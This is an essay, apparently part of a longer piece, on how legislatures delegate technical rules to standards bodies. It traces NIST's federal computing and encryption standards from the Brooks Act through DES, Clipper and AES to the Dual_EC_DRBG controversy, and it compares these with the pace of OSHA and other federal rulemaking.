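# How Standards Bodies Have Handled Technical Rules Delegated by Legislatures, and What This Predicts for AI Safety Standards

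## How legislatures hand technical rules to standards bodies

A standards body is a public or private organisation that writes technical specifications for others to follow. Legislatures rely on these bodies because statutes usually state only a general aim. A law may require voting machines to be accurate or federal computers to be secure, then give an agency or industry committee a mandate, which is an instruction to set the specific error rates or key lengths. In the United States, the president issues some mandates by executive order, and a later president can revoke those without the approval of Congress.

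Legislatures have long handed technical rules to standards bodies, but artificial intelligence (AI) has made the practice more important. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi traces a series of executive orders, starting in 2013, that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, the job of setting guidance for cybersecurity and later for AI. The results of earlier mandates give some evidence of how well this is likely to work.

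### Why legislatures delegate, and what goes wrong

The most obvious reason legislatures delegate technical rules is that they lack the expertise to write them. An official history that Choi quotes describes American weights and measures before Congress founded NIST's predecessor in 1901 as "a whole galaxy of entirely arbitrary standards". Legislators could not sort those out by debate, and they can't settle the details of encryption that way either. They also hope delegation will be faster, since a committee can amend a specification without waiting for a vote in two chambers.

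Legislators also delegate to avoid political blame, though they don't state this reason in statutes. A legislator can demand safety and leave someone else to tell an industry what it will cost. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) worked through much of the 1990s on a rule to prevent muscle and joint injuries at work, and issued it in November 2000. Congress then struck it down by joint resolution, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012).

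The same rule shows the effect of a staff shortage. OSHA typically assigns about five staff to a new standard. To finish the injury rule quickly, it used nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office and half its economists, and work on several other standards suffered.

Delay and thin staffing are easy to document, but capture is harder to show. Capture means that a party whose interests differ from the purpose of the mandate controls or heavily influences the standard. The obvious candidates are the companies that will have to comply, because they usually have the most engineers to send to the committee. A weak standard alone doesn't prove capture, since it can also result from honest disagreement about what is feasible. Standards also become outdated as the technology changes, often because no law requires anyone to revise them.

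### Four legal arrangements

Legislative mandates differ in who writes the standard and what gives it force. In the simplest arrangement, an agency writes the standard itself, as NIST did for federal computers after the Brooks Act of 1965.

Congress lets a private industry body write the cybersecurity standards for the power grid. A federal regulator approves the standards or sends them back. Once approved, they bind the companies that run the grid.

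Under US wiretap law, industry writes the standard, which needs no advance approval. A phone company that follows it gets a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects whoever follows a named standard from liability or penalty. States have borrowed the idea. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 shields businesses from lawsuits over data breaches if they have put in place suitable security controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST is a government agency, so a safe harbour can also be based on a government document. Choi objects to such laws on the grounds that NIST's recent frameworks avoid concrete metrics and allow a broad range of practices, which makes conformity weak evidence that a system is secure.

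The European Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a harmonised standard, which supports a particular EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may still prove compliance another way.

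The arrangement determines who suffers when a standard is late. If an agency is late writing binding rules, the regulated companies carry on as before. If a safe-harbour or harmonised standard is late, the legal duty can still take effect, and companies must then comply without an easy way to show that they do.

### NIST and the preference for private standards

NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, is involved in six of the nine cases that follow. It was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, and it works mainly on measurement, calibration and quality assurance. It is not a regulator and has no general power to inspect or fine companies. It also doesn't control other federal agencies' standards work, according to the Standards Portal, a reference site. A NIST document is binding only when another legal act makes it so. The U.S. Code gives NIST a convening role on cyber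 risks to critical infrastructure, instructing it to "facilitate and support" a voluntary, industry-led set of standards.

That deference to industry is general federal policy. Congress wrote it into section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which, despite the year in its title, became law on 7 March 1996, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The section requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, to consult those bodies, and to join their committees where that serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may use a different standard if the consensus one conflicts with other law or is "otherwise impractical", but the agency's head must send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees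 agencies. That office reports the explanations to Congress every year.

A consensus standard here is one whose makers follow an open, balanced process that includes due process, a route of appeal and consensus. The *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) counts 83 cases in which agencies still use a government standard in place of a consensus one. Agencies added two in fiscal year 2024 and withdrew none. The count excludes the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately. It also excludes government standards that have no similar consensus standard, so it measures how often agencies reject industry's text, not how much they write themselves.

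The Consumer Product Safety Commission kept its own rule on bunk beds because it wanted more protection against children getting trapped than the industry standard offered. It also rejected a private standard on lead in candle wicks as technically unsound. So the exception works when an agency has the staff to evaluate a standard critically and is willing to reject it.

### How an old edition stays in the law

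Agencies usually bring a private standard into a rule through incorporation by reference. The rule names the document instead of reprinting it, and the document then has the force of the rule. According to the Office of the Federal Register (2023), incorporation by reference lets agencies meet their duty to publish rules by referring to material already published elsewhere.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a reference covers only the approved edition of a document, not later revisions. A private committee therefore can't change federal law by publishing a new edition, but the old edition stays in force until the agency completes another rulemaking.

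OSHA's forklift rule shows how a regulation based on a fixed edition of a standard can fall out of date. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required OSHA to adopt existing consensus standards within two years of the Act's taking effect, and let it skip public comment. On 29 May 1971 OSHA adopted a forklift rule based on the 1969 edition of B56.1, a standard of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body. ANSI has since revised B56.1 twelve times. OSHA did not propose an update until February 2022, when it acknowledged that a truck built in 1990 would typically follow the 1988 edition rather than the 1969 one (Federal Register, 2022). The proposal covers only truck design and construction, so the construction-site provisions on operation and maintenance would still refer to the 1969 edition. In July 2026 the government moved the update to its list of long-term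 actions, which usually means no progress for at least six months, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026).

The outdated forklift standard has probably done only modest harm, since manufacturers kept up with the newer editions anyway. The harm would be worse in a field where the law is the main reason anyone complies. The forklift case is not unusual. OSHA's standards cite or draw on about 200 consensus standards, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA first adopted them.

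### Three measures of time

The time a standard took can be measured in several ways. Suppose a legislature orders a standard for electronic door locks. The dates below are invented.

| Date | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | The law passes | The clock starts |
| January 2014 | The standards body adopts version 1 | Time to standard: 4 years |
| July 2015 | A laboratory certifies the first lock | Time to use: 18 months |
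| January 2022 | The body adopts version 2 | Revision interval: 8 years |

Time to standard runs from the mandate to the first adopted standard. Time to use runs from a standard's adoption to the first certified product or the first date on which someone must comply. The revision interval is the time between major versions. In the example, the body adopts the standard after four years, but the public waits five and a half years for a certified lock.

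OSHA's time to standard for forklifts was a matter of months because it adopted a finished text, but its revision interval has already passed 55 years. A legislature can prevent such delays by requiring periodic reviews. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its technology-based standards for hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years, whereas the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 sets no timetable for OSHA's revisions.

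### How long ordinary rulemaking takes

These figures mean little without a comparison to ordinary rulemaking, which is also slow. If Congress had left the technical detail to a regulator, the agency would have had to publish a proposal, take comments, and publish a final rule with its reasons.

The most thorough count of how long rules take is GAO's study of workplace safety, which covers all 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. They took from 15 months to 19 years, measured from when OSHA first announced the work in the Federal Register or, failing that, listed it on its regulatory agenda. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) covers four agencies but only 16 significant rules, drawn at random from those issued between January 2006 and May 2008. It relies on the agencies' own best estimates of when work began, and GAO warns that the sample does not represent all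 agencies or all rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a figure from the advocacy group Public Citizen for economically significant rules, broadly those with an annual effect of $100 million or more. That figure is measured from a rule's first appearance on the regulatory agenda, which may come well after work has started.

| Source | Rules | Average time to final rule |
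|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2012 | 58 OSHA standards | 7 years 9 months |
| GAO, 2012 | The 9 of those 58 with time frames set by statute or court order | 4 years 7 months |
| GAO, 2009 | All 16 rules | Just over 4 years |
| GAO, 2009 | 4 from the Food and Drug Administration | 7 years |
| GAO, 2009 | 4 from EPA | 5½ years |
| GAO, 2009 | 4 from the Department of Transportation | Just over 3 years |
| GAO, 2009 | 4 from the Securities and Exchange Commission | Just over 1 year |
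| Legal Planet, 2016 | Economically significant rules | About 2½ years |

OSHA is at the slow end for reasons particular to it. Courts require it to show that a standard is feasible in each industry, and they review its evidence more strictly than that of most agencies. A small-business panel, when the law requires one, adds about eight months. OSHA's priorities also shift with each new head, roughly every three years. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that speakers at a 2022 workshop put the whole process at 10 to 12 years, but GAO's count from actual dates is better evidence than their estimate. Rushing a standard is also risky. In 1992 a court struck down the quickest standard in GAO's set, a 15-month update of exposure limits for over 400 air contaminants, because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance.

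The average of 4 years 7 months is probably the closest match for a delegated standard, since those nine rules were also issued under an outside order. It is only a rough guide because the group is small and Congress waived some of the usual steps for at least three of the rules, so the deadlines don't fully explain the shorter time. All of GAO's averages also leave out work that never reached a final rule. OSHA had been working on a silica standard since 1997 and still had not issued one when GAO reported in 2012.

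The two routes are also hard to compare because a final rule has legal force, while a finished NIST guideline may bind nobody. When a standard becomes mandatory only after a later step, the fair comparison is between the time an agency takes to make a rule and the total time it takes to finish the standard and bring it into use.

### The choice of cases

The nine cases are hand-picked. Each has a dated mandate, a technical subject close to computing or communications, and enough records to show when the standard appeared and who worked on it. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) criticise this approach in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, arguing that researchers have mostly chosen precedents for AI regulation by intuition and have probably missed key points of regulatory design as a result. Their search scored US federal agencies on five measures, including the number of restrictions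 in an agency's rules and the share of its staff with doctorates. The EPA ranked first by a wide margin and several financial regulators ranked near the top, but none of the nine cases comes from these agencies. The workshop that Narayanan and colleagues describe selected banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices, of which only cybersecurity overlaps with the nine cases.

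Eight of the nine cases are American and six involve NIST, so one agency's budget and habits affect much of the record. Scandals and missed deadlines lead to audits and hearings, while a standard that arrives on time and works leaves few records, which probably makes delegation look worse than it is. Mandates that produced nothing are easy to overlook, which biases the sample the other way. The share of the nine that ran late is therefore a poor estimate of how often standards run late in general, but the cases are much better evidence of how the delays came about.

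## Federal computing standards under the Brooks Act, 1965 to 1996

The earliest of the nine cases began as an attempt to save money. Federal agencies had 2,188 computers in 1965, and switching manufacturers was often expensive because an agency's data and programs wouldn't work on a rival's machine. On 30 October 1965 Congress passed the Brooks Act, which made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for recommending uniform federal computing standards to the president. According to GAO's *The Federal Information Processing Standards Program* (1978), the aim was to let agencies exchange equipment, software and data, and buy from any of several compatible suppliers. The Secretary passed the work to the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST).

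The mandate was weak because the Act carried no funding and gave the bureau no power to make policy, as Burns and Radack (1977) pointed out in the bureau's own account of its work, *A Ten Year History of National Bureau of Standards Activities*. The details came more than a year later. In a letter of December 1966, the White House budget office asked for standard character sets, storage media, connections between machines and programming languages, and for ways to measure software performance.

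### The first twenty years of output

President Johnson approved the first three Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) in November 1968, three years after the Act. After ten years the bureau had issued 27 standards, along with 11 guidelines and 6 management documents. Most of the standards dealt with storage media and codes. FIPS 13, for instance, covered the rectangular holes in punched cards, and several others assigned codes to states, counties and congressional districts. The bureau had adopted 20 of the 27 from industry bodies, changing them where needed.

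Choi counts another 97 FIPS from 1976 through 1986. That count seems to include guidelines and revised editions, so it is probably not comparable with the earlier figure. In *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications*, NIST's list of withdrawn FIPS, the numbering had reached only about 125 by the end of 1986, and many of the entries are guidelines. The better comparison is with the 44 documents of the first decade, which means output roughly doubled.

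The bureau estimated that a standard took about three years if the government wrote it alone. Defining the need took about six months, drafting a year, and consulting agencies and the public another five months. Approval, printing and agencies' own instructions took up the rest. A standard developed with ANSI took about five years, because the joint committee needed a year to agree on its scope and almost three more to write the text. Burns and Radack blamed volunteer labour, infrequent meetings and a lack of urgency.

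Neither figure is long compared with the four to eight years that GAO found for many federal rules. But the estimates leave out the wait before work began on a subject.

The bureau was slow to take up subjects because it had few people. In fiscal year 1973, it devoted about 21 staff-years to federal standards and 7 to industry committees. Congress gave it $20.6 million for Brooks Act work from 1965 to 1975, and annual funding did not reach $2 million until fiscal 1971. Over a slightly longer period, to 1977, the bureau received about two-thirds of the funding it requested.

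Twelve GAO reports commented on the bureau's work under the Act, and they consistently found its resources inadequate, as the bureau's own history does. In 1975, for example, GAO found agencies separately evaluating similar software products with no common standard to judge them by. The budget office had given the bureau that job in 1966, but bureau officials told GAO that they had neither the money nor the staff to do it. GAO's 1978 audit also criticised how the programme managed the resources it had, and faulted the Commerce Department for saying little about the programme's scope or direction in its budget requests.

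Nobody checked whether agencies followed the standards. Federal purchasing rules made some of them binding, but an agency head could waive a standard after consulting the bureau. In 1971 the bureau proposed that agencies report their compliance to the budget office, but five years later no reporting system existed.

### Programming languages

A programming language takes much more work to standardise than a punched card. The bureau started with COBOL, a language for business and administrative tasks that its staff had helped develop since 1959. ANSI approved a COBOL standard in 1968, and the bureau adopted the entire text as FIPS 21 four years later, in 1972.

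Even with a written standard, manufacturers' compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, handled COBOL inconsistently. In April 1973 the bureau, with the General Services Administration and the Defense Department, set up a service to test compilers against the standard. Discrepancies later fell about tenfold. By the end of the first decade, more than 61% of domestic federal installations with general management computers used COBOL. Burns and Radack concede that the bureau's effect on COBOL's popularity is hard to isolate, so the drop in discrepancies is better evidence that the standard worked.

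FORTRAN, the main language for scientific calculation, took much longer to become a federal standard. ANSI had published a standard in 1966, but its specifications were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the bureau declined to adopt it. At the bureau's request, ANSI's committee reconvened in 1967. It issued clarifications in 1969 and 1971, then decided it had to revise the entire standard. A draft went out for comment in March 1976, and the new edition is dated 1978. Meanwhile, the bureau was writing programs to test FORTRAN compilers, which took eight years because it lacked funds. FORTRAN became a federal standard in 1980, about 15 years after the Brooks Act.

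BASIC, a simpler language for short interactive programs, reached the same point that year. The bureau had begun work on it in 1973 because every minicomputer seemed to come with its own dialect. The table combines Choi's adoption dates with the dates in NIST's withdrawal list.

| Language | First federal standard | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 1972 | February 2000 |
| BASIC | 1980 | July 1997 |
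| FORTRAN | 1980 | November 1998 |
| Pascal | 1985 | July 1997 |
| Ada | 1985 | February 2000 |
| MUMPS | 1986 | November 1998 |
| SQL | 1987 | February 2005 |
| C | 1991 | February 2000 |

The 1980 standards for BASIC and FORTRAN introduced a strict rule that agencies could use only approved languages, then COBOL, FORTRAN and BASIC, for programs they developed or acquired. The bureau expected the rest of the industry to follow because of the government's purchasing power. This was optimistic, since the federal share of American computers had fallen from 8.7% in 1965 to 4.1% in 1975, and federal sales made up less than 1% of the largest manufacturer's total.

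An agency that wanted to use another language now needed written approval from the Secretary of Commerce. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) asked the Secretary to let its director waive certain FIPS, and the Secretary refused. According to a CIA memo attached to the National Bureau of Standards' *Department of Commerce's Computer Science and Technology Program Plan for FY 1981* (1981), Commerce agreed as a compromise to send bureau staff with security clearances to hear requests at the CIA, which presented two on 9 June 1981. Commerce also said it was moving to give all agency heads waiver authority.

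The restrictions later loosened. By the mid-1980s the bureau had dropped the approved-languages rule. It had discouraged programmers from using features outside the standards, but in its 1985 Pascal standard it conceded that such features could be very useful. The 1987 standard for SQL, a database language, let agency heads approve waivers, and the 1991 standard for C let them do so without a written request.

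By then many agencies had stopped waiting. A 1984 bureau guide noted that the government already made extensive use of programs in C and in nonconforming versions of BASIC. C became a federal standard seven years later and was the last language that NIST added.

Approved programming languages also became outdated. The federal COBOL standard was in its fifth edition by January 1995, with an average of under six years between editions. But the federal FORTRAN standard still specified ANSI's 1978 text when NIST withdrew it in 1998.

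### Guidelines for developing software

The bureau also wanted to change how agencies wrote and maintained software. It estimated in 1983 that maintenance took 60% to 70% of the resources spent on application software.

FIPS 38, issued in February 1976, gave detailed instructions on what to document at each stage of a project. Six years later the bureau held a workshop on how well the standard was working, and Choi draws on the proceedings. At the workshop, the bureau acknowledged that many software users did not know about its guidelines. One participant blamed programmers for not treating documentation as an important part of the job. The more common view was that documentation did not lend itself to standardisation, and that following FIPS 38 had not produced useful results.

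FIPS 101, issued in June 1983, recommended that a team start a project by writing a plan for validation, verification and testing. Validation meant checking that the finished program met its requirements, and verification meant checking during development that the work was consistent and complete. The bureau assumed the waterfall method, in which a team finishes its planning before it writes any code.

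The waterfall method works for building bridges, but it worked poorly for software. According to Choi, teams that used it typically ran late and over budget, and built features that did not meet users' needs. Commercial firms that ignored the method produced better software for less money. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended removing the waterfall assumption from military software standards. NIST acknowledged in 1989 that firms in a competitive market often ignored the approach it advocated.

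FIPS 101 also left the hardest decision, how much testing was enough, to the user. Teams were supposed to choose their tests according to the project's size, budget, schedule and importance. Two teams could both follow the guideline and test to very different depths, so an auditor would have had little to check. FIPS 132, a related guideline from 1987, set no minimum verification tasks for noncritical software.

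### Complexity and its rivals

Choi explains this record by arguing that federal standards became less valuable as the things they standardised became more complex, an argument first published on the legal site Lawfare in March 2024. Almost any code for California will do, as long as everyone uses the same one. A programming language has many more rules, but they can still be written down and a compiler tested against them. There was no agreed practice for good software development and no objective way to measure it. Choi treats the bureau's encryption standards as an exception that supports the argument, because an encryption algorithm does one mathematical job and experts can compare the strength of candidates.

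COBOL was complicated, yet its standard worked for years, apparently because the bureau could run a compiler through a set of tests and count the failures. FIPS 101 had no such tests. Whether anyone can test for compliance may therefore matter more than how complex a standard is, though complex standards are usually harder to test.

Choi's comparison has a problem, however, because FIPS 38 and FIPS 101 were guidelines that users could depart from, while agencies had to follow the language standards or get a waiver. People may have ignored the guidelines simply because they could. The bureau's own history partly answers this objection. Burns and Radack say the bureau issued guidelines when a subject did not suit a strict standard, or when it could not finish one in time. In the first case, the guidelines lacked legal force because the subject was difficult.

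Ignorance may also have played a part. GAO's *Wider Use of Better Computer Software Technology Can Improve Management Control* (1980) found that computer specialists at many agencies did not know about newer and better methods, and that others were reluctant to adopt them. GAO thought that using those methods appropriately would save significant sums. On this view, the guidance needed better promotion, and some of the failure that Choi attributes to software came from ordinary resistance to change. But this does not easily explain the workshop participants who had tried FIPS 38 and found it unhelpful.

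Lack of money explains the delays better than it explains the lack of interest. Tight funding clearly slowed the FORTRAN tests. After the government strengthened the programme in fiscal 1979, the FORTRAN and BASIC standards followed within about two years, although ANSI's completion of its FORTRAN text in 1978 must also have helped. By fiscal 1981 the bureau had $11.75 million for standards, compared with about $4.2 million for all its Brooks Act work in 1977, an increase well above inflation. FIPS 101 came out two years later. The extra money produced more documents, but it didn't get people to use the ones on software development.

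Complexity does not explain the long delay in interface standards either. These standards would have let an agency plug one company's disk drive into another company's computer, a narrow technical problem. In July 1970 the head of GAO, Elmer Staats, urged Congress to have the bureau develop one. The first, FIPS 60, appeared around 1979, judging by its place in the numbered series.

The manufacturers had an interest in delay, since an agency that could mix equipment from several companies would no longer depend on one. According to Burns and Radack, six large manufacturers dominated the industry committees because they could afford full-time standards staff, while most smaller producers and nearly all users couldn't. The bureau reported steady progress on industry standards except those the big manufacturers didn't want, including standards for device interfaces and disk formats. GAO's 1978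 audit found that manufacturers sometimes delayed standards and that the government relied on industry too much. A GAO statement, *ADP Standards* (ADP, or automatic data processing, was the usual term for computing), added that it was hard to get enough users to take part. This is good evidence of capture, but it concerns only a few subjects where the manufacturers had strong interests, and it doesn't explain what happened to FIPS 38 or FIPS 101.

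The growth of commercial software did more to undermine the language standards. Once agencies could buy finished products written in any language, they had less reason to insist on COBOL. Choi argues that the rigidity of the FIPS programme helped push agencies toward commercial products. That may be so, but the government's shrinking share of the computer market suggests that most of the shift would have happened anyway. The shift also cannot explain the poor reception of FIPS 38. The government was still custom-developing more than 90% of its software in 1985, three years after the workshop, so agencies had plenty of their own code to document.

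Congress changed its policy mostly after the retreat had begun. A 1987 law concentrated the bureau's computing work on security and privacy, and a 1988 law directed it to help industry commercialise new discoveries. The bureau had already dropped its approved-languages rule. NIST then withdrew a batch of magnetic tape and floppy disk standards in March 1992 and FIPS 38 in August 1995. The act directing agencies to prefer private standards did not become law until March 1996.

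NIST cited that act when it explained the withdrawals, but it also gave practical reasons. Many of its standards had fallen behind the industry versions they were based on, and in some cases products that met NIST's standards were widely available. The act probably hastened NIST's withdrawal of the language standards between 1997 and 2005, but it can't have caused agencies to ignore the software guidelines more than a decade earlier.

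## Encryption standards from DES to Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST's computing standards have had the most influence in encryption. Encrypting data means scrambling it with a secret number, the key, so that only someone with the key can read it. In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards started a computer security project under the general mandate of the Brooks Act. One of the project's first goals was a standard encryption algorithm for sensitive but unclassified data.

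### DES and the 56-bit key

The bureau called for algorithms in May 1973, but none of the responses met its criteria. A second call in August 1974 brought in one candidate, from IBM, which had been developing encryption for banks. According to Kostyuk and Landau's *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (2022), the bureau had no cryptographer on its staff at the time of the first call, so it relied on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Smid and Branstad, in *The Data Encryption Standard*, a history they wrote at the bureau in 1988, add that the bureau asked the NSA to supply an algorithm if nobody else did.

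After the NSA's review, IBM changed the algorithm's S-boxes, the substitution tables at its core. Some of the design criteria were classified, so critics suspected the NSA had hidden a trap door in the tables, a weakness only it could exploit. An internal NSA history confirmed decades later that the agency had also pushed for a 56-bit key when IBM wanted 64 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who knows no shortcut must try keys until one works, which on average means trying half of them. In October 1975 the cryptographer Martin Hellman wrote to the bureau describing a machine that could do this, with a million chips each testing a million keys a second. He put its cost at $20 million. It would find a 56-bit key in about ten hours on average. A 64-bit key would take 256 times as long, or about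 three and a half months.

The bureau held two workshops in 1976, one on the suspected trap door and one on the cost of a longer key. Participants found no trap door. Vendors and users agreed that a longer key would have cost little, but they thought 56 bits would be enough for 10 to 15 years, and some worried that a change would make their products impossible to export. The bureau published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) unchanged on 15 January 1977, three years and eight months after its first call.

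The critics were right about the key but apparently wrong about the S-boxes. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, an official history, concludes that the new S-boxes strengthened DES against attacks that were not yet public in 1977. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), a member of one of the teams that evaluated DES said the NSA wanted it to be as strong as possible because American banks and agencies would use it. He also said the evaluators never expected it to last so long. His account is hard to reconcile with the pressure for a shorter key. The NSA seems to have strengthened the algorithm in one respect and weakened it in another, and outsiders at the time had no way to tell which change strengthened it.

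DES became the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world. By 1988 one American clearing house was using it to protect payments worth $1.5 trillion a week. The bureau reviewed the standard about every five years, and organisations that had installed DES equipment tended to support keeping it.

In 1997 volunteers linked thousands of computers and found a DES key in 96 days. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and two companies built a special-purpose machine called Deep Crack, which found one in 56 hours. Kostyuk and Landau put its cost at $250,000, while NIST's history gives about $130,000, which may cover only the chips. Either figure is roughly 1% of Hellman's estimate.

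In 1999 NIST advised agencies to build new systems with Triple DES, a slower method that applies DES three times with two or three keys. It withdrew DES on 19 May 2005, 28 years after publishing it. Users in 1976 had predicted that the key would last 10 to 15 years, which was about right, but the standard stayed in force for about twice that long.

### The Clipper Chip

NIST's relationship with the NSA became more formal in the late 1980s. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made NIST responsible for security standards for unclassified federal computers, but instructed it to use the NSA's "technical advice and assistance". In 1989 the agencies signed an agreement that set up a working group with three members from each. If the members disagreed, they could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense. Kostyuk and Landau argue that Defense would almost always have won such a dispute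 because of its national security mission.

NIST's members of the group wanted a federal standard for digital signatures based on RSA, which industry already used. The NSA's members opposed it, and a senior NIST official, Raymond Kammer, overruled his staff. In 1994 NIST adopted the method the NSA preferred, and it added RSA only in 1998. Few people outside the two agencies knew about the argument, so many cryptographers assumed that NIST had ignored them.

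The Clipper Chip caused a more public dispute. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a tamper-resistant chip that would encrypt communications with SKIPJACK, a classified NSA algorithm with an 80-bit key. The chip used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key, and government agencies would each hold part of that copy. The chip also sent extra data with each message, which an investigator with a court order could use with the stored parts to decrypt the message.

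NIST proposed the system as a federal standard and received 320 comments, 318 opposed and 2 in support. It dismissed the objections, reasoning that a voluntary standard could do no harm, and approved the system in February 1994, less than ten months after the announcement. Choi notes, however, that the NSA had already spent about ten years on the algorithm.

The government had asked five outside experts to examine SKIPJACK, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Their report changed few minds, since many critics objected to the escrow itself. Later in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the chip's encryption without letting the government obtain the key. The standard therefore could not reliably give the government access to keys, which was the feature that distinguished it from ordinary encryption.

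Clipper then failed in the market. Manufacturers expected foreign customers to refuse products whose keys the US government held, and they didn't want to make separate versions for different countries. The NSA used SKIPJACK in its own security cards, but there was little other demand, and the government had virtually abandoned key escrow by 2001. Some vendors sold systems that let a company recover data its own employees had encrypted, so buyers evidently accepted key recovery when they controlled the keys.

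### The AES competition

After Clipper, NIST needed a replacement for DES that people outside the government would trust. Miles Smid, who led the work at NIST, writes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that his team had no money to pay for outside research, so it ran a contest. The winner would get the honour of designing the federal standard, and researchers who attacked the entries would get material for academic papers.

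| Date | Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | NIST announces the project and asks for comments on draft requirements | |
| April 1997 | 73 people discuss the requirements at a workshop | |
| September 1997 | NIST issues the formal call | |
| August 1998 | Designers present their algorithms in California | 15 |
| March 1999 | Researchers compare security and software speed in Rome | 15 |
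| August 1999 | NIST chooses the finalists | 5 |
| April 2000 | Researchers compare hardware performance in New York | 5 |
| October 2000 | NIST selects Rijndael | 1 |
| December 2001 | NIST approves it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) | 1 |

NIST let the public help choose the key length for AES, which had been the most disputed feature of DES. Workshop participants favoured 128 and 256 bits, and the formal call required 128, 192 and 256. A 128-bit key has 2^72 times as many possible values as a DES key, so a faster version of Deep Crack would be useless against it.

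The workshop attracted few academics, who rarely had the time or travel budget for a government meeting. NIST held all its later conferences alongside academic ones. NIST received 21 entries, 15 of them complete, and by the Rome meeting researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15.

Attendees in Rome also filled in a sheet saying which algorithms should go forward. Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and 1 against. NIST treated the vote as unofficial, but its five finalists were the five with the best scores. In New York, NIST asked a designer from each of the five teams which algorithm they would favour other than their own. The designers from the other four teams all chose Rijndael. They wanted it to scramble the data more times than its design specified, but NIST left the design unchanged.

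The AES competition won trust largely because outsiders could check each step. Designers had to publish their specifications and source code, and NIST published reports explaining its choices. Some Europeans had predicted that NIST would choose IBM's entry, MARS, so the choice of a Belgian design was good evidence that the contest was fair. NIST took just under five years to produce the final standard, about as long as the average rule in GAO's 2009 study, even though it started without a candidate.

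NIST was also lucky. Smid's team worried that an NSA entry would discredit the contest whether it won or lost, but the NSA didn't submit one. The team also worried that the NSA might report a classified flaw in a candidate, which would have forced NIST to reject the algorithm without saying why. The agencies discussed this problem without finding a good solution, but it never arose.

A laboratory validated the first AES product within four months of the standard's publication. By 2021 NIST's programme had validated more than 5,770 implementations, compared with fewer than 700 for DES over 30 years. The NSA approved AES for classified data in 2003. NIST later set up a board to recheck its cryptographic publications, starting with AES (Mouha and Dworkin, 2021, *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*).

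Smid also describes a NIST-sponsored 2018 study of the economic benefits. The study found a net benefit of $844.5 million among the 74 organisations that supplied usable figures, about 29 times the costs. It also estimated a benefit of $250 billion for whole industries by extrapolating from a larger group of respondents. Kostyuk and Landau cite the larger figure, but the smaller one is much better supported.

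### How Dual_EC_DRBG could be predicted

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable. Computers usually produce them with a pseudorandom generator, a formula that expands a short random number into a long stream. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST approved four of these generators in Special Publication 800-90. The NSA backed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It appeared only in the Special Publication, although Kostyuk and Landau call it a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS).

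Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly even when s is enormous, but cryptographers knew no practical way to find s from P and sP.

The standard specified two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, its state, and repeats these steps:

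1. Calculate sQ, take its x-coordinate, drop 16 bits and output the rest.
2. Calculate sP and use its x-coordinate as the next value of s.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. This person sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which yields a short list of candidates for the point sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives

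d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, and anyone who knows it can calculate every later output. A little more output is enough to identify the right candidate.

The same trick works with ordinary multiplication. Let Q = 5 and d = 7, so that P = 35. If the state is 4, the output is 4 × 5 = 20 and the next state is 4 × 35 = 140. Someone who knows d can multiply the output by 7 to get the next state, 140, without knowing the current one. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find d by dividing 35 by 5, but the equivalent calculation on the curve is impractical. If someone had chosen P and Q at random, a suitable d would still exist, but nobody would know it.

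### The warnings and the withdrawal

The NSA took Dual_EC_DRBG to ANSI and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) before NIST considered it. ANSI's fees keep out most universities, and only national standards bodies can join ISO. Kostyuk and Landau think the NSA went to these bodies first to avoid academic scrutiny. In a leaked memo that reporters linked to Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA called getting a standard approved "a challenge in finesse".

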